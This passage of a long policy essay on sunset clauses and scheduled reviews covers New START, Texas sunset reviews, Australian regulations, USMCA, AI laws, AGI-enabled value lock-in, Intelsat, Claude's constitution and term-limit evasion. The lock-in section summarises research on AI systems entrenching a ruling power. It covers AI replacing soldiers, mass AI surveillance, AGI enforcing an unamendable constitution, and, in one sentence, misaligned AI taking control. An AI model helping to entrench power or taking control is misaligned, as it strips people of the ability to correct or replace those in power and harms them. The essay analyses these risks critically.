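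New START's expiry changed less in practice than on paper, because inspections had stopped in 2020 and Russia had suspended its participation in 2023, although it promised to respect the treaty's limits. Some Americans wanted to be free of those limits because China was building up its own arsenal. A treaty with no end date might not have survived either. In 2019 the United States withdrew from a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles that had none. Still, a government that withdraws from a treaty has to act openly and defend its choice, whereas New START ended without either side having to do anything.

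### When an expiry date forces a decision

Legislators are most likely to make a real decision about renewing a law when its expiry would stop something they or their voters would miss and they have no easy substitute for renewal. Expired authorizations don't meet these conditions because the programs still receive money. Section 702 will not fully meet them until the court's approval runs out in March 2027, and even then an executive order could weaken the pressure on legislators to decide.

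If expiry would hurt too many people, however, legislators will renew almost anything to avoid it, and whoever minds expiry least can set the terms of renewal. This happened to the Democrats with the tax cuts in 2010. Separate expiry dates for the popular and disputed parts would have made it easier to judge each on its merits, but the sponsors of the disputed part would have had good reason to refuse separate dates.

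The renewal also needs a separate vote, held when legislators have evidence to use. House leaders prevented such a vote on the weapons ban by leaving it off the agenda, and Section 702's supporters may avoid one by putting the renewal in the defence bill. A legislature could require its leaders to schedule a separate vote before the deadline, and require an independent evaluation some months earlier. The law would also have to produce evidence within its term, which the weapons ban did not do because it exempted a large stock of weapons.

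Limits on extensions are harder to get right. Without them, legislators can put off a decision for years, as they did with the research credit. But New START allowed only one extension, and once the parties had used it, they lost the simplest way to keep the treaty's limits on nuclear weapons. For a law whose sudden loss would be dangerous, a safer design would require a vote by a fixed date and keep the law in force if the vote failed to produce a replacement. But like Condorcet's plan, this would give those who benefit from the old law a reason to block agreement on a new one.

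## Scheduled reviews of agencies, regulations and treaties

An expiry date can force legislators to vote, but it doesn't provide evidence to inform the vote. Some governments therefore require a review before the date. Officials must examine how a law or agency has worked, hear from the people it affects, and recommend renewing, changing or ending it. Legislators still make the decision, and the law or agency still expires unless they renew it. Colorado passed the first American law of this kind in 1976, and Texas followed in 1977.

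### How Texas reviews an agency

Most Texas agencies cease to exist on a set date unless the legislature passes a bill to continue them, usually for another 12 years. The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset in Texas* (2025) lists 134 agencies and other bodies due for review over the next 12 years, or about 22 every two years. The commission consists of ten legislators and two members of the public, and it has its own staff.

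An agency under review first writes a report on itself. The commission's staff then study its work, take confidential comments from anyone affected, and publish their recommendations. They start with whether the state still needs the agency. They also consider whether it duplicates another agency's work, whether it could regulate less heavily, and whether Texas would lose federal money by closing it. The commission holds a public hearing and later votes on what to recommend. The legislature then considers a bill through its usual process. If none passes, the agency has up to a year to wind up its business.

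Some bodies under review, such as river authorities and agencies created by the state constitution, do not face abolition. Nine of the 12 bodies reviewed in 2024 and 2025 were exempt, according to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Final Results of Sunset Reviews 2024-25* (2025).

### The end of the Texas Lottery Commission

One of the other three was the Texas Lottery Commission, which ran the state lottery and regulated charity bingo, so it both raised money from gambling and policed it. By 2023 it was in trouble over couriers, companies that take orders online and buy lottery tickets for their customers. Its staff had known about couriers since 2015 but had never asked the legislature for guidance, and they first raised the subject in the report they had to write for the review.

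In May 2024 the staff of the Sunset Advisory Commission criticized the Texas Lottery Commission's governing board as passive but found that Texas still needed the agency. They considered whether to regulate or ban lottery couriers to be outside their remit. After a hearing at which the agency's leaders struggled to answer questions, the legislators and public members on the Sunset commission voted to continue the agency for 12 years, with a narrower review after four. *Texas Lottery Commission Staff Report with Commission Decisions* (Sunset Advisory Commission, 2024) records that they also told the staff to investigate the agency's leadership further.

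The second investigation examined thousands of pages of internal documents. In 2016 the agency's own lawyers had listed several ways in which couriers might be breaking the law. The executive director, Gary Grief, nevertheless had staff tell one courier that it did not need a licence, and the agency never asked the state's attorney general for an opinion. Couriers eventually accounted for an estimated 9 per cent of the lottery's draw-game sales. Grief retired halfway through the first review and did not respond to requests for an interview, according to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Texas Lottery Commission Staff Evaluation* (2025).

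The legislature then went further than its reviewers had advised. It let the renewal bill fail and passed a different one, which a senator had introduced almost two months after the filing deadline. The Texas Tribune's *Texas Lottery Commission to be disbanded as state game gets new restrictions* (2025) reports that this law abolished the agency and moved the lottery to the state's licensing department from September 2025. The law also banned couriers. The lottery will end on 1 September 2029 unless the legislature continues it after another review.

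The scheduled review made the agency disclose a problem it had kept from legislators for eight years. A count of abolished agencies can mislead, because Texas still has a lottery after abolishing the agency that ran it.

### Results and criticism in Texas

The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* counts 603 reviews since 1977. The legislature abolished 42 agencies and programmes outright, or 7 per cent of those reviewed, and merged or transferred another 54. Since 2001 it has adopted 80 per cent of the commission's recommendations, most of which concern how an agency should work rather than whether it should exist. The commission puts total savings and extra revenue at $1.1 billion, or $17 for every dollar spent on the commission since 1985.

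The savings figure is less reliable than it looks. According to an earlier summary by the Sunset Advisory Commission, it comes from fiscal notes, which forecast what a bill will cost or save. Nobody has to check afterwards whether the money was saved. For the 2024 and 2025 round of reviews, the commission expects net savings of about $135 million over five years, but it attributes more than $147 million to a single change in prison rehabilitation programmes, so the rest of the round is forecast to have a small net cost.

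Official estimates of the return have also fallen, from about $27 per dollar in 2009 to $25 in 2013 and $17 now. The comparison is rough because the periods start in different years, but one would expect a decline if the early reviews dealt with the most wasteful agencies.

The Texas Public Policy Foundation's *Sunset Review* (2019), a guide from a conservative research institute, makes the more serious criticism that a process meant to shrink government now tends to enlarge it. Legislators must pass a renewal bill to keep an agency they need, so interest groups try to add provisions that could never pass alone. Defenders of tax cuts for high earners exploited the same weakness in 2010 by tying them to popular tax cuts. Removing the pressure to pass these bills, as the institute proposes, would also remove legislators' main reason to act on a review.

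In 2019 the Texas legislature failed to renew the state's plumbing board, although both chambers had passed bills to continue it. The bills differed, and the House rejected the compromise version by 78 to 68, even after a member warned that the plumbing code would expire too. The Texas Tribune's *Texas plumbing board and laws abolished after legislative strife* (2019) reported that the board had until September 2020 to close. The Sunset Advisory Commission records that Governor Greg Abbott suspended the abolition by executive order within three weeks. The legislature renewed the board in 2021.

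### Why other states dropped the process

By 1982, 36 states had some form of sunset law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Sunset Proposals*. Stephens (1982), in *The Status of Sunset in the States*, surveyed 35 of them for Common Cause, a citizens' lobby that had promoted these laws. States had reviewed nearly 1,500 agencies in about five years and abolished almost one in five. In a third of the states, agencies had also fixed problems before a review began.

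Some of the terminations ended agencies that had already stopped operating. Mississippi scheduled 16 agencies for review in 1980 and found that only one was still operating. Later reviews had fewer defunct agencies to end. States had ended 271 boards and agencies by 1982, but only 54 more by January 1989.

Alabama took on too many reviews at once. In 1977 its House voted on more than 200 agencies in three hours, or less than a minute each, and it did the same the next year. A typical review elsewhere took about 500 hours of staff time. Soon after these votes, the Comptroller General of the United States cited Alabama to Canada's auditor general as an example of mistakes to avoid, because its legislature had "overwhelmed itself".

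The public seldom took part in these reviews. In most states, 25 people or fewer attended the average hearing, and a third of respondents to Stephens's survey heard only from the licensed professions. Pressure from professional associations was the main reason legislators rejected reviewers' advice. Olson's theory of distributional coalitions predicts this result.

North Carolina repealed its sunset law in 1981 and gave the remaining reviews to a legislative committee. South Carolina repealed its own in 1998. Over 20 years its auditors had carried out 117 reviews and recommended ending 15 programmes or agencies, but the state ended only two minor ones. Legislators concluded that the reviews cost much more than they saved, according to the Center for Effective Government's *Sunset Commissions* (2006). The same article cites a 2001 survey in which 16 states still had a sunset process and 16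 had dropped theirs. *Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose, 2015) lists only five repeals by 2010, partly because it counts inactive and irregular sunset programmes separately.

| Reviews | Number reviewed | Ended | Share ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 states, 1976–81 (Stephens) | Nearly 1,500 | Almost one in five | Almost 20% |
| 11 states, 2005–14 (Baugus and Bose) | 505 | 104 | 21% |
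| The same states without Ohio | 231 | 25 | 11% |
| South Carolina, 20 years to 1998 | 117 | 2 | 2% |

Ohio raises the average because it reviews many small and temporary committees.

Evidence on the wider economic effects of sunset laws is poor. Baugus and Bose cite a 2009 dissertation by Jonathan Waller, who found no statistically significant difference in spending between states with and without them. But the Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws* summarizes research by Tanner Jones and Ryan Quandt (2025), who found that adopting one was associated with a 27 per cent rise in output per person within ten years. Closing a few boards is very unlikely to have caused such a large rise. Most states adopted their laws between 1976 and 1981, when high oil prices were enriching several of them, and the estimate shrinks when the researchers exclude states without a good match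 for comparison. Their finding that gains fade after about five years is more plausible because it matches the record of terminations.

### Australia's ten-year limit on regulations

American sunset laws mostly apply to agencies, whereas Australia's Legislation Act 2003 sets expiry dates for regulations and other rules that ministers or agencies make under powers from Parliament. These rules lapse on the first 1 April or 1 October on or after the tenth anniversary of their registration, according to the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Sunsetting of legislative instruments* (2025). The lawyer Stephen Argument recounts in *Is ‘Sunsetting’ Limping Off into the Sunset?* that four Australian states had used similar schemes since the 1980s.

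About 18 months before each date, the attorney-general gives Parliament a list of the rules due to lapse. *Lists of Sunsetting Legislative Instruments*, on the Federal Register of Legislation, collects these lists. The agency responsible for each rule then reviews it. If the agency no longer needs the rule, it should repeal it immediately. To keep the rule, the agency must make and register it again, and either chamber of Parliament can usually strike down the new version. An agency that runs out of time can ask for a postponement.

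Because the agency reviews its own rules, it has more reason to keep them than the independent staff in Texas would. But it also loses any rule it forgets to review.

The Attorney-General's Department reports that a committee reviewed the Act in 2009 and found it successful. This is little evidence of how well expiry works, because the first rules were not due to lapse until 2015. In 2012 the Australian Government warned that reviewing and remaking so many rules might place "acute demands" on officials and on businesses that wanted to comment. Parliament then spread out the expiry dates and allowed thematic reviews, which give rules on the same subject a shared new expiry date so that an agency can review them together. These changes improve the reviews, but they also let some rules last longer than ten years. Many other rules are exempt from expiry.

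### Ending a whole body of rules at once

In September 2022 the British government introduced the Retained EU Law (Revocation and Reform) Bill, which would have ended most regulations inherited from the European Union on 31 December 2023 unless ministers acted to keep them or postponed the date. This gave British agencies about 15 months to prepare, compared with the decade Australia gave its agencies.

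Officials first had to find the regulations. The government's public list grew from about 2,400 laws to about 4,800 by May 2023. Any law that a department overlooked could have expired without anyone deciding to abolish it. Kemi Badenoch, the business secretary, dropped the general expiry that month, arguing that officials were spending their time working out which laws to preserve instead of working on reform. The Act that Parliament passed in June kept laws in force unless they were among the 587 it listed for revocation.

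President Trump tried a similar approach by executive order on 9 April 2025. He told the main federal energy and environmental agencies to add expiry dates to a large set of existing regulations by 30 September. Each regulation would lapse a year later unless the agency invited comments on the regulation's costs and benefits and extended it, for up to five years at a time. The order could not end any regulation by itself, because each agency had to amend its own rules. In October 2025 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees interstate electricity and gas, proposed expiry dates for only about fifty regulations that it considered outdated.

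The American plan also had a legal weakness. Courts require federal agencies to give reasons for repealing a regulation. If one lapses because nobody had time to review it, the agency may have no reason to offer.

### The North American trade agreement

Unlike New START, the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, in force since July 2020, schedules a review long before it expires. It runs until 2036, but the three governments had to meet in its sixth year and decide whether to extend it to 2042. If any of them declined, they would hold a review every year and could still agree to an extension later.

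The United States declined to renew the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA) on 1 July 2026. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, cited trade deficits and other shortcomings (*US Refuses USMCA Renewal, Pact Remains Active*, 2026). The agreement stayed in force (CBS News, *U.S. says it won't extend key trade deal with Canada and Mexico*, 2026), but the refusal triggered annual reviews (Van Dyk, *U.S. rejects CUSMA renewal, triggers annual review process, cites deal’s ‘shortcomings’*, 2026). The three countries had still not renewed it by early November (Mendoza, *North America Trade Deal Faces Yearly Review*, 2026).

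This design gives the governments ten years to settle their differences before the agreement ends, so a government loses little by refusing to extend it. After a refusal, a company deciding whether to build a factory that needs 15 years to pay for itself can no longer count on the agreement for that long. This uncertainty hurts Mexico and Canada more because they depend much more on the American market than the United States depends on theirs, and the United States can use each annual review to ask for concessions. Keeping the agreement in force doesn't guarantee free trade either. Mendoza reports that by November the United States was charging a 50 per cent tariff on about $20 billion of Canadian goods.

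### Reviews and expiry dates in AI law

Two of the best-known AI laws use scheduled reviews and have no expiry date. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires the European Commission to consider every year whether to change the lists of prohibited and high-risk uses. The Commission must also report on the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that. California's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models requires the state's technology department to recommend updates to key definitions each year from 2027, but the old definitions stay in force if legislators don't act on the recommendations.

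In 2024, Utah passed a law that requires some businesses to disclose when customers are dealing with AI, and set it to expire in May 2025. The legislature extended it to July 2027 before it had been in force for a full year, so legislators had little evidence about how it worked.

Supporters of temporary AI laws can cite Gersen's argument that legislators know least about new risks. Their case is strongest for technical definitions. A law that covers only models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power may, within a few years, miss dangerous systems or burden harmless ones. But companies have little reason to invest in complying with a law that may soon expire, and the public may lose a protection because legislators are too busy or divided to renew it. Frequent reviews, with power to update the definitions, would keep them current without putting the whole law at risk,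 including parts that should go out of date more slowly, such as a duty to report serious accidents.

The length of a temporary law matters more when technology changes fast. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives approved a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Supporters presented it as a pause that would spare companies from having to follow different rules in different states. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, objected that AI was advancing too quickly for a ten-year ban. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

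### Using AI to review rules

If each of the 4,800 laws on the British list had needed the 500 hours of a typical American agency review, the work would have taken 2.4 million hours, or a year's work for about 1,300 people. This is an upper estimate, because many regulations are short and need far less time. If AI cut the average to 50 hours, about 130 people could do the work in a year.

Governments have begun to try this. In July 2025 Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, ordered the use of AI to look for conflicts and redundant requirements in the state's regulations. The same month, *The Washington Post* reported that the US housing department had used an AI tool to reach decisions on more than 1,000 sections of its regulations in under two weeks. An employee there said the tool had made several errors, including misreading the law. AI systems have improved a great deal since then, but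 a department would still need to know how often they make mistakes.

AI could do much of the reading, such as finding rules that overlap, cite repealed laws or go beyond the statute that authorizes them. It would help less with the problem Alabama had, which was that legislators could properly consider only a limited number of decisions. Interest groups can also use AI to write more and longer submissions, which reviewers then have to assess. Mistakes also do more harm when laws expire by default. If a tool had wrongly marked 2 per cent of the British laws as unnecessary and nobody had checked, 96 laws that people still needed would have lapsed.

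## Why advanced AI could end unplanned resets, and proposals for temporary commitments

Many governments and constitutions have ended in a coup, a revolution or a lost war, but advanced AI might make such endings much rarer. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do all tasks at least as well and as cheaply as a human, would make it possible to build institutions that pursue the same goals for millions of years. The researchers discuss what would be feasible and say little about how likely such institutions are. If they are right, planned resets might become almost the only way to break up entrenched power.

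### Why governments fall, and how AGI could prevent it

Foreigners bring down many governments. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years before Germany lost the war, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before Spanish conquistadors and their native allies invaded. Outsiders can also weaken a regime without attacking it. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in communism because people in freer countries were obviously richer and happier. A world government would face neither threat. Finnveden and his colleagues think one would be feasible if enough of the world wanted it, though they do not predict it. In the Forethought essay *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill adds that rival states might also last indefinitely if technology made defence much easier than attack.

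Ageing and death change governments too. A dictator's successor may have different ideas, and in a democracy new generations of voters replace old ones. AGI systems would not have to die, and medical advances might stop people from ageing. Estimates of how much this would matter differ widely. Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China, but an analysis by the researcher Anders Sandberg suggests that without ageing the average dictator would hold power for only four more years. Both could be right, because most dictators fall for other reasons before they die of old age. Ending ageing would therefore matter much more once those other threats to their rule were gone.

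New technologies can also change what people value and who has power. Farming brought people together in larger groups, which favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. These upheavals would stop once people had invented every major technology. Finnveden and colleagues think new technologies might stop threatening governments well before that, because an invention would be very unlikely to let a powerless group defeat a coalition that had as many loyal AI systems as it wanted.

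The last danger is rebellion. Rulers depend on soldiers, police and officials, and a coup can succeed if these people start it or refuse to stop it. Loyal AI systems could replace them. This would also remove a common reason for rulers to treat their subjects well. Babylonian kings, for example, cancelled debts partly because they needed soldiers and labourers.

Rebels without help from inside the government would have to organize under surveillance. On one estimate, it cost about $10 an hour in 2022 to rent eight AI chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain. If human-level AI needed no more than that, using it to watch one person constantly would have cost about $88,000 a year. The price of computation has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade, which would bring the annual cost down to between about $300 and $15,000 ten years later. The researchers think a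 dominant government could probably manage with much less surveillance if it controlled the most destructive weapons and prevented unauthorized space travel.

### What the argument assumes

Finnveden and colleagues assume that developers can align AGI, meaning make it reliably pursue the goals they intend, and that one institution has uncontested military and economic power. Nobody has yet solved the alignment problem, but the researchers think a dominant institution could succeed by solving an easier version of it. Human-level AI would be enough, so the institution wouldn't need to control systems much more intelligent than their overseers. It could also ban rival systems, which would let it use safe methods even if they were slow and expensive. If developers can't align AI at all, the researchers expect misaligned AI to take control, so ordinary politics would probably not continue in that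 case either.

They are less sure that an AI's goals would stay the same over time. Computers can preserve data almost perfectly, but an AI that acts in the world has to keep learning, and what it learns could change its goals or its understanding of the words that define them. One remedy is to let several AIs judge each case separately and follow the majority. If each has a 1 per cent chance of having drifted, the majority will be wrong about 0.03 per cent of the time with three AIs and about 0.001 per cent with five. But this works only if the AIs drift independently, because five are no safer than one if the same argument would change all their minds.

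An institution that feared such arguments could keep its AIs away from them, or even stop philosophical and technological progress. The researchers are therefore most confident that goals would stay stable in an institution that remains on Earth for millions of years and accepts complete stagnation. They know of no convincing reason its goals would have to drift, but they admit they cannot identify and rule out every possible cause.

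### How an AGI could enforce a constitution

MacAskill describes how a dominant power could try to make a constitution permanent. It would train an AGI to understand the text and aim to enforce it, then give the AGI the power to do so. The AGI might run the country itself, or the government might build all military and police AIs to obey the constitution, to stop anyone from building disloyal ones, and to consult the AGI in unclear cases. The government would store copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, in several places in case someone destroyed one. It would periodically reload the original AGI to check that the working systems still followed the constitution after learning new things. Two countries could enforce a treaty in much the same way if each could verify that the other's military and police AIs would obey it.

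MacAskill compares reloading the original AGI to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution means, instead of relying on the Supreme Court. But by 1791 the two men already disagreed about whether the Constitution allowed a national bank. An original AGI would also know nothing of events since its training. Someone would have to brief it, and that person could influence its answer by choosing what to tell it. Finnveden and colleagues suggest briefing several copies in different ways and comparing their answers. This would make manipulation harder, though they accept that it may not remove all arbitrariness.

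A government would not need all of this technology at the start. MacAskill imagines leaders who can probably hold on to power for 10 years, use that time to secure another 20, and then use those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this reaching "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose they have a 5 per cent chance of losing power in each period, however long it is. Their chance of lasting ten periods, or 10,230 years, would be about 60 per cent. This assumes that rulers can keep doubling the period without increasing the risk, which no government has ever managed.

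### Hanson's objections

The economist Robin Hanson had already criticized MacAskill's views on lock-in in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review on his blog Overcoming Bias of MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Hanson pointed out that firms, cities and nations can outlive their members indefinitely, yet their values often change, and that software deteriorates even though it does not die. He doubted that an AGI would store its values in a separate part of its mind that learning could not affect. He also thought one power could take over the world only if an AI's abilities grew extremely suddenly, which he considered unlikely.

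The comparison with firms is not very strong, because a firm cannot bring back its founders unchanged to inspect their successors, whereas an institution built on AGI might be able to. Software is a better comparison. An old program can fail because the systems around it have changed, even if its code has no errors. Similarly, a perfectly preserved AGI might misjudge a world very different from the one it was trained on. The government could prevent this only by limiting change in the world as well. Hanson's doubts about a takeover are mainly reasons to doubt a global lock-in. A government could still use AGI to entrench itself in one country, although it would have foreign rivals.

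Hanson also warned that any central power strong enough to limit competition and give people time to reflect on their values might end up freezing those values. A world authority set up to enforce planned resets would carry the same danger. But Finnveden and colleagues note that advanced AI could make an institution stable against everything except changes that people have endorsed in advance, such as the result of a democratic vote. Such an institution could prevent a revolution and still let voters replace the government or rewrite the constitution.

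### Making new commitments temporary

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill proposes that major new laws and institutions should need reauthorization after a set period, such as 20 years. He cites Jefferson's letter to Madison in support. He thinks temporary commitments make most sense for questions people do not yet know enough to decide well, such as what rights to give AIs, how to use resources in space, and how to govern a project to build AGI. Since the proposal applies to new laws, it would not affect existing privileges.

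An expiry date helps only if people can still undo what the law allowed. MacAskill thinks settlers might be able to defend other star systems indefinitely. If so, a temporary right to claim star systems would in effect be permanent. A temporary ban on claims would keep more options open. But if the ban lapsed because governments could not agree to renew it, as happened with the New START treaty, a race for territory could follow.

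MacAskill also suggests that a law could expire after a certain amount of computation instead of a number of years. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could drive a century of technological progress in just a few years. A law with a 20-year term might then be badly out of date long before its first review. If AI systems do most of the research and make many of the decisions, the amount of computation should be a better measure of change than the number of years.

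Suppose a law expires after the world's computers have done as much work as they would do in 20 years at today's rate. If the rate doubles every year, the total after *t* years, measured in years of work at today's rate, is

(2ᵗ − 1)/ln 2,

which reaches 20 after about 3.9 years. If the rate doubles every six months, the law expires after about 2.4 years, and if it does not grow at all, the law lasts the full 20.

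If legislators renewed the law for the same amount of computation each time and the rate kept doubling every year, the second term would last less than a year and the third about seven months. They would soon be as overwhelmed as Alabama's legislators were in 1977. They could avoid this by recalculating the amount from the latest rate at each renewal.

Computation is still an imperfect measure. Better algorithms let AI do more with the same chips, so a law could expire too late, while a boom in video games could make it expire too early. The companies and governments with the largest data centres could also hide some of their computation to delay an expiry date, or run extra computation to bring it forward. A law could expire after 20 years or a set amount of computation, whichever came first. Because more computation does not make people deliberate faster, the law could also have a minimum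 term of perhaps two years to give legislators time to think.

### Intelsat's interim agreements

MacAskill gives Intelsat, the international organization that built the first global network of communications satellites, as a successful example of a temporary commitment. Governments set it up under interim agreements in 1964, began negotiating definitive agreements in 1969, and brought those into force in 1973. MacAskill says the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

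The interim terms strongly favoured the United States. COMSAT, a private company that Congress had authorized to build a satellite system, managed the network. Each member's votes depended on its share of the investment, and COMSAT held more than half. On major questions, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's share by at least 12.5 percentage points, according to the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). COMSAT therefore needed some support from other members, but they could not outvote it.

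The agreement required Intelsat's governing committee to recommend permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969. The United States then had to call a conference within three months, and members were to aim for new arrangements by 1 January 1970. But the interim agreement had no expiry date. Its final article kept it in force until a definitive agreement replaced it, so COMSAT would have remained in charge if the talks had failed.

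The talks took 27 months. Abbott Washburn led the American delegation for most of that time and also chaired the conference. In the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (1985), he said the main issue was how far to internationalize an organization that had been "very much a creature of the United States". Membership had grown from 11 countries to 69 by the time the talks began. The United States eventually accepted a 40 per cent limit on any member's vote and allowed members to set up regional satellite systems. COMSAT would manage the network for six more years, after which Intelsat's own staff would take over and contract out as much of the work as practicable. The agreement came into force on 12 February 1973, according to the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1981), more than three years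 after the target date.

Intelsat is good evidence that provisional terms can lead to real revision, because its strongest member, the United States, gave up much of its control. The case is weaker evidence that provisional terms make the first agreement easier to reach. The interim agreement provided that all parties to the permanent arrangements would have a chance to help set general policy, which suggests that other governments wanted more say in future. But the United States had the technology, and some of those governments might have joined even if the first terms had been permanent, rather than be left out.

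Intelsat also shows little about how a reauthorization clause would work, because its members had agreed to renegotiate but not to end the old arrangements on a set date. The United States made concessions even though it could have kept the interim terms by refusing to agree to new ones. Washburn partly credited COMSAT's managers for recognizing that the organization had to change, though he had worked closely with them and may have been generous. Other members also had some bargaining power, because they could leave with three months' notice and European countries wanted satellites of their own. People living under a dominant AGI-based institution might have no such alternatives.

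### A one-month convention and a one-year constitution

MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, suggests starting with much shorter commitments. "Viatopia" is his word for a society on course for a very good future, even if nobody yet knows what that future should look like. Once developers have built aligned human-level AI, the leading country would invite representatives of every country to a convention. The delegates would have one month to write a constitution for the world after AGI, covering questions such as the rights of AIs and the use of space. If they needed longer, they could adopt a constitution for one year and then renegotiate it, and could do this repeatedly. MacAskill thinks governments are much more likely to accept a month of deliberation than decades of it. He also thinks they could decide later whether to continue, with better information and advice from more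 advanced AI.

MacAskill (2026), in *Idea*, proposes using a measured threshold instead of letting the leading country choose the date. A panel of experts, guided by technical benchmarks, would decide when AI had begun to speed up progress explosively. The United States would promise in advance to pause its most advanced AI development for a month at that point and host a convention. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too. This trigger would leave less to a ruler's discretion than a Babylonian debt edict did. But governments would have to agree on who chose the experts, and a company close to a breakthrough would have good reason to dispute the panel's decision.

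The original proposal leaves open what would happen if the year ended without agreement. If the one-year constitution lapsed, the world could face the interregnum that Madison feared while AI was causing rapid change. If it continued, countries that liked its terms would have a reason to block a new one.

In a comment on the proposal, Jacob Watts objected that conventions of ever greater length would leave the world "gradually locked in for larger and larger stretches of time". If the constitution's first term lasted one year and each later term were twice as long as the one before, eight terms would cover 255 years. The eighth alone would last 128 years, so many people would live and die without a chance to revise it. These terms grow in the same way as the periods of rule in MacAskill's account of lock-in escape velocity.

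Watts also pointed out that leaders who extend their own power want the same thing throughout, whereas delegates may change their minds as they deliberate. Longer terms would also be reasonable if delegates had good grounds for greater confidence in their decisions. But delegates have power too, and a longer term gives them more time to make themselves hard to replace. A maximum term of 20 years would stop the doubling as long as later conventions could not abolish the limit, so the founders would have to entrench at least that rule. MacAskill, in a passage of his 2022 book that Hanson quotes, calls this kind of problem the "lock-in paradox" because people may need to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values.

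### How Anthropic revises Claude's constitution

AI companies already write documents to shape their models' values. On 22 January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its model Claude. Anthropic uses the constitution at several stages of training, and it covers the company's main public models but not all of its specialized ones. Joe Carlsmith, who helped to write the constitution, sees it more as a guide to raising the model than as a law for the model to follow (Carlsmith (2026), in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*).

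The AGI in MacAskill's example would stop people from changing its constitution. Anthropic's document has nearly the opposite aim. In it, Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine appropriate human oversight, and generally to prioritize this over its other values when they conflict, because training may have given the model mistaken beliefs or flawed values that people need to correct.

Anthropic calls Claude's constitution "a living document" and promises to keep an up-to-date version on its website. It asked outside experts and earlier Claude models for comments, and says it will probably do so again for future versions. But its announcement set no date for a revision and gave no outside body the power to demand or approve one. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, the blogger Zvi points out that the document also does not specify who has to approve changes. He wants Anthropic to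 promise to always consult Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character there, and the latest Claude Opus model, and to announce publicly when it overrules either. This would make revisions more open, but Anthropic would still make the final decision.

Lawfare adds that AI constitutions do not come from a democratic process, and that no independent body settles disputes about what they mean. In a passage written in Claude's voice, Dorf on Law's *What SCOTUS Could Learn From the New Constitution for Claude* (2026) compares Claude's constitution with the US Constitution, which is very difficult to amend but gives people outside the government a legitimate part in changing it. The public has no such role with Claude's constitution.

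Zvi thinks it is much too early to make the document hard to amend. A company that discovers a mistake should also be able to fix it without waiting for a scheduled review. A required review could still be useful if Anthropic had some reason to avoid reopening a particular rule.

An expiry date would also work differently for an AI model than for a statute. Courts can stop applying a law once it lapses, but a trained model keeps the values it has learned until its developer retrains or withdraws it. A planned reset would therefore have to cover the models in use as well as the written law.

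## Whether an expiry date can bind those in power

Legislators can set an end date for an agency or a tax break and rely on officials to apply it. An end date for the people who run the government is harder to enforce, because they command those officials. Presidential term limits are the best evidence of whether such a date can work, since they require a president to leave office on a known date.

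### Presidents at the end of their terms

In *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (2020), Versteeg, Horley and colleagues surveyed almost every country whose constitution has limited presidential terms since 2000. They found that presidents reached the end of their last permitted term 234 times, in 106 countries. They counted an attempt to evade the limit when a president took formal action, such as proposing an amendment, or other concrete steps that caused serious unrest. There were 60 attempts, including six that would have benefited a former or future president, and 40 of the 60 succeeded.

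The researchers put the share of presidents who tried to stay past their term limits at about a third, but their own counts give about a quarter. They put it at about half outside the strongest democracies. Overall, term limits failed roughly one time in six. The limits probably also deterred some presidents from trying. Jerry Rawlings of Ghana admitted that he had wanted to stay but did not try because he knew he would fail.

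| Method | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amending the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Adopting a new constitution and restarting the count of terms | 5 | 5 |
| Getting a court to reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Installing a successor the president hoped to control | 6 | 2 |
| Delaying elections | 3 | 3 |

None of these leaders openly ignored the constitution, and 46 of the 60 attempts came from leaders who had first won power in democratic elections. Most preferred to amend the constitution because that made it lawful to stay. Rwanda's constitution made term limits harder to change than most other provisions by requiring a referendum as well as a three-quarters vote in both chambers. In 2015 parliament and 98.9 per cent of voters approved an amendment that could keep President Paul Kagame in office until 2034.

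The strongest presidents tried to abolish term limits entirely, and all 16 attempts to do so by amendment succeeded. Of the 15 attempts to add a single term, 11 failed.

Evasion has continued since the survey ended in 2018. *Overstaying Their Welcome* (Grothe and Vaughan, 2026), a Freedom House report, counts at least 36 countries whose current head of state changed the rules on term limits or benefited from a change. Most African presidents increasingly obeyed the limits between 2000 and 2015, but the trend then reversed. By 2024, the leaders of 14 African countries had stayed for more than two terms, according to the Africa Center for Strategic Studies' *Term Limit Evasions and Coups in Africa* (2024).

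### Who made the limits hold

Popular resistance stopped far more presidents from extending their terms than courts did. In 12 of the 15 failed attempts at amendment, Versteeg and colleagues found that the president met opposition he did not expect. They explain this partly by what the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification. People hide their dislike of a government when it seems risky to speak, so the president overestimates his support. An amendment to extend his term then gives all his opponents something to oppose together.

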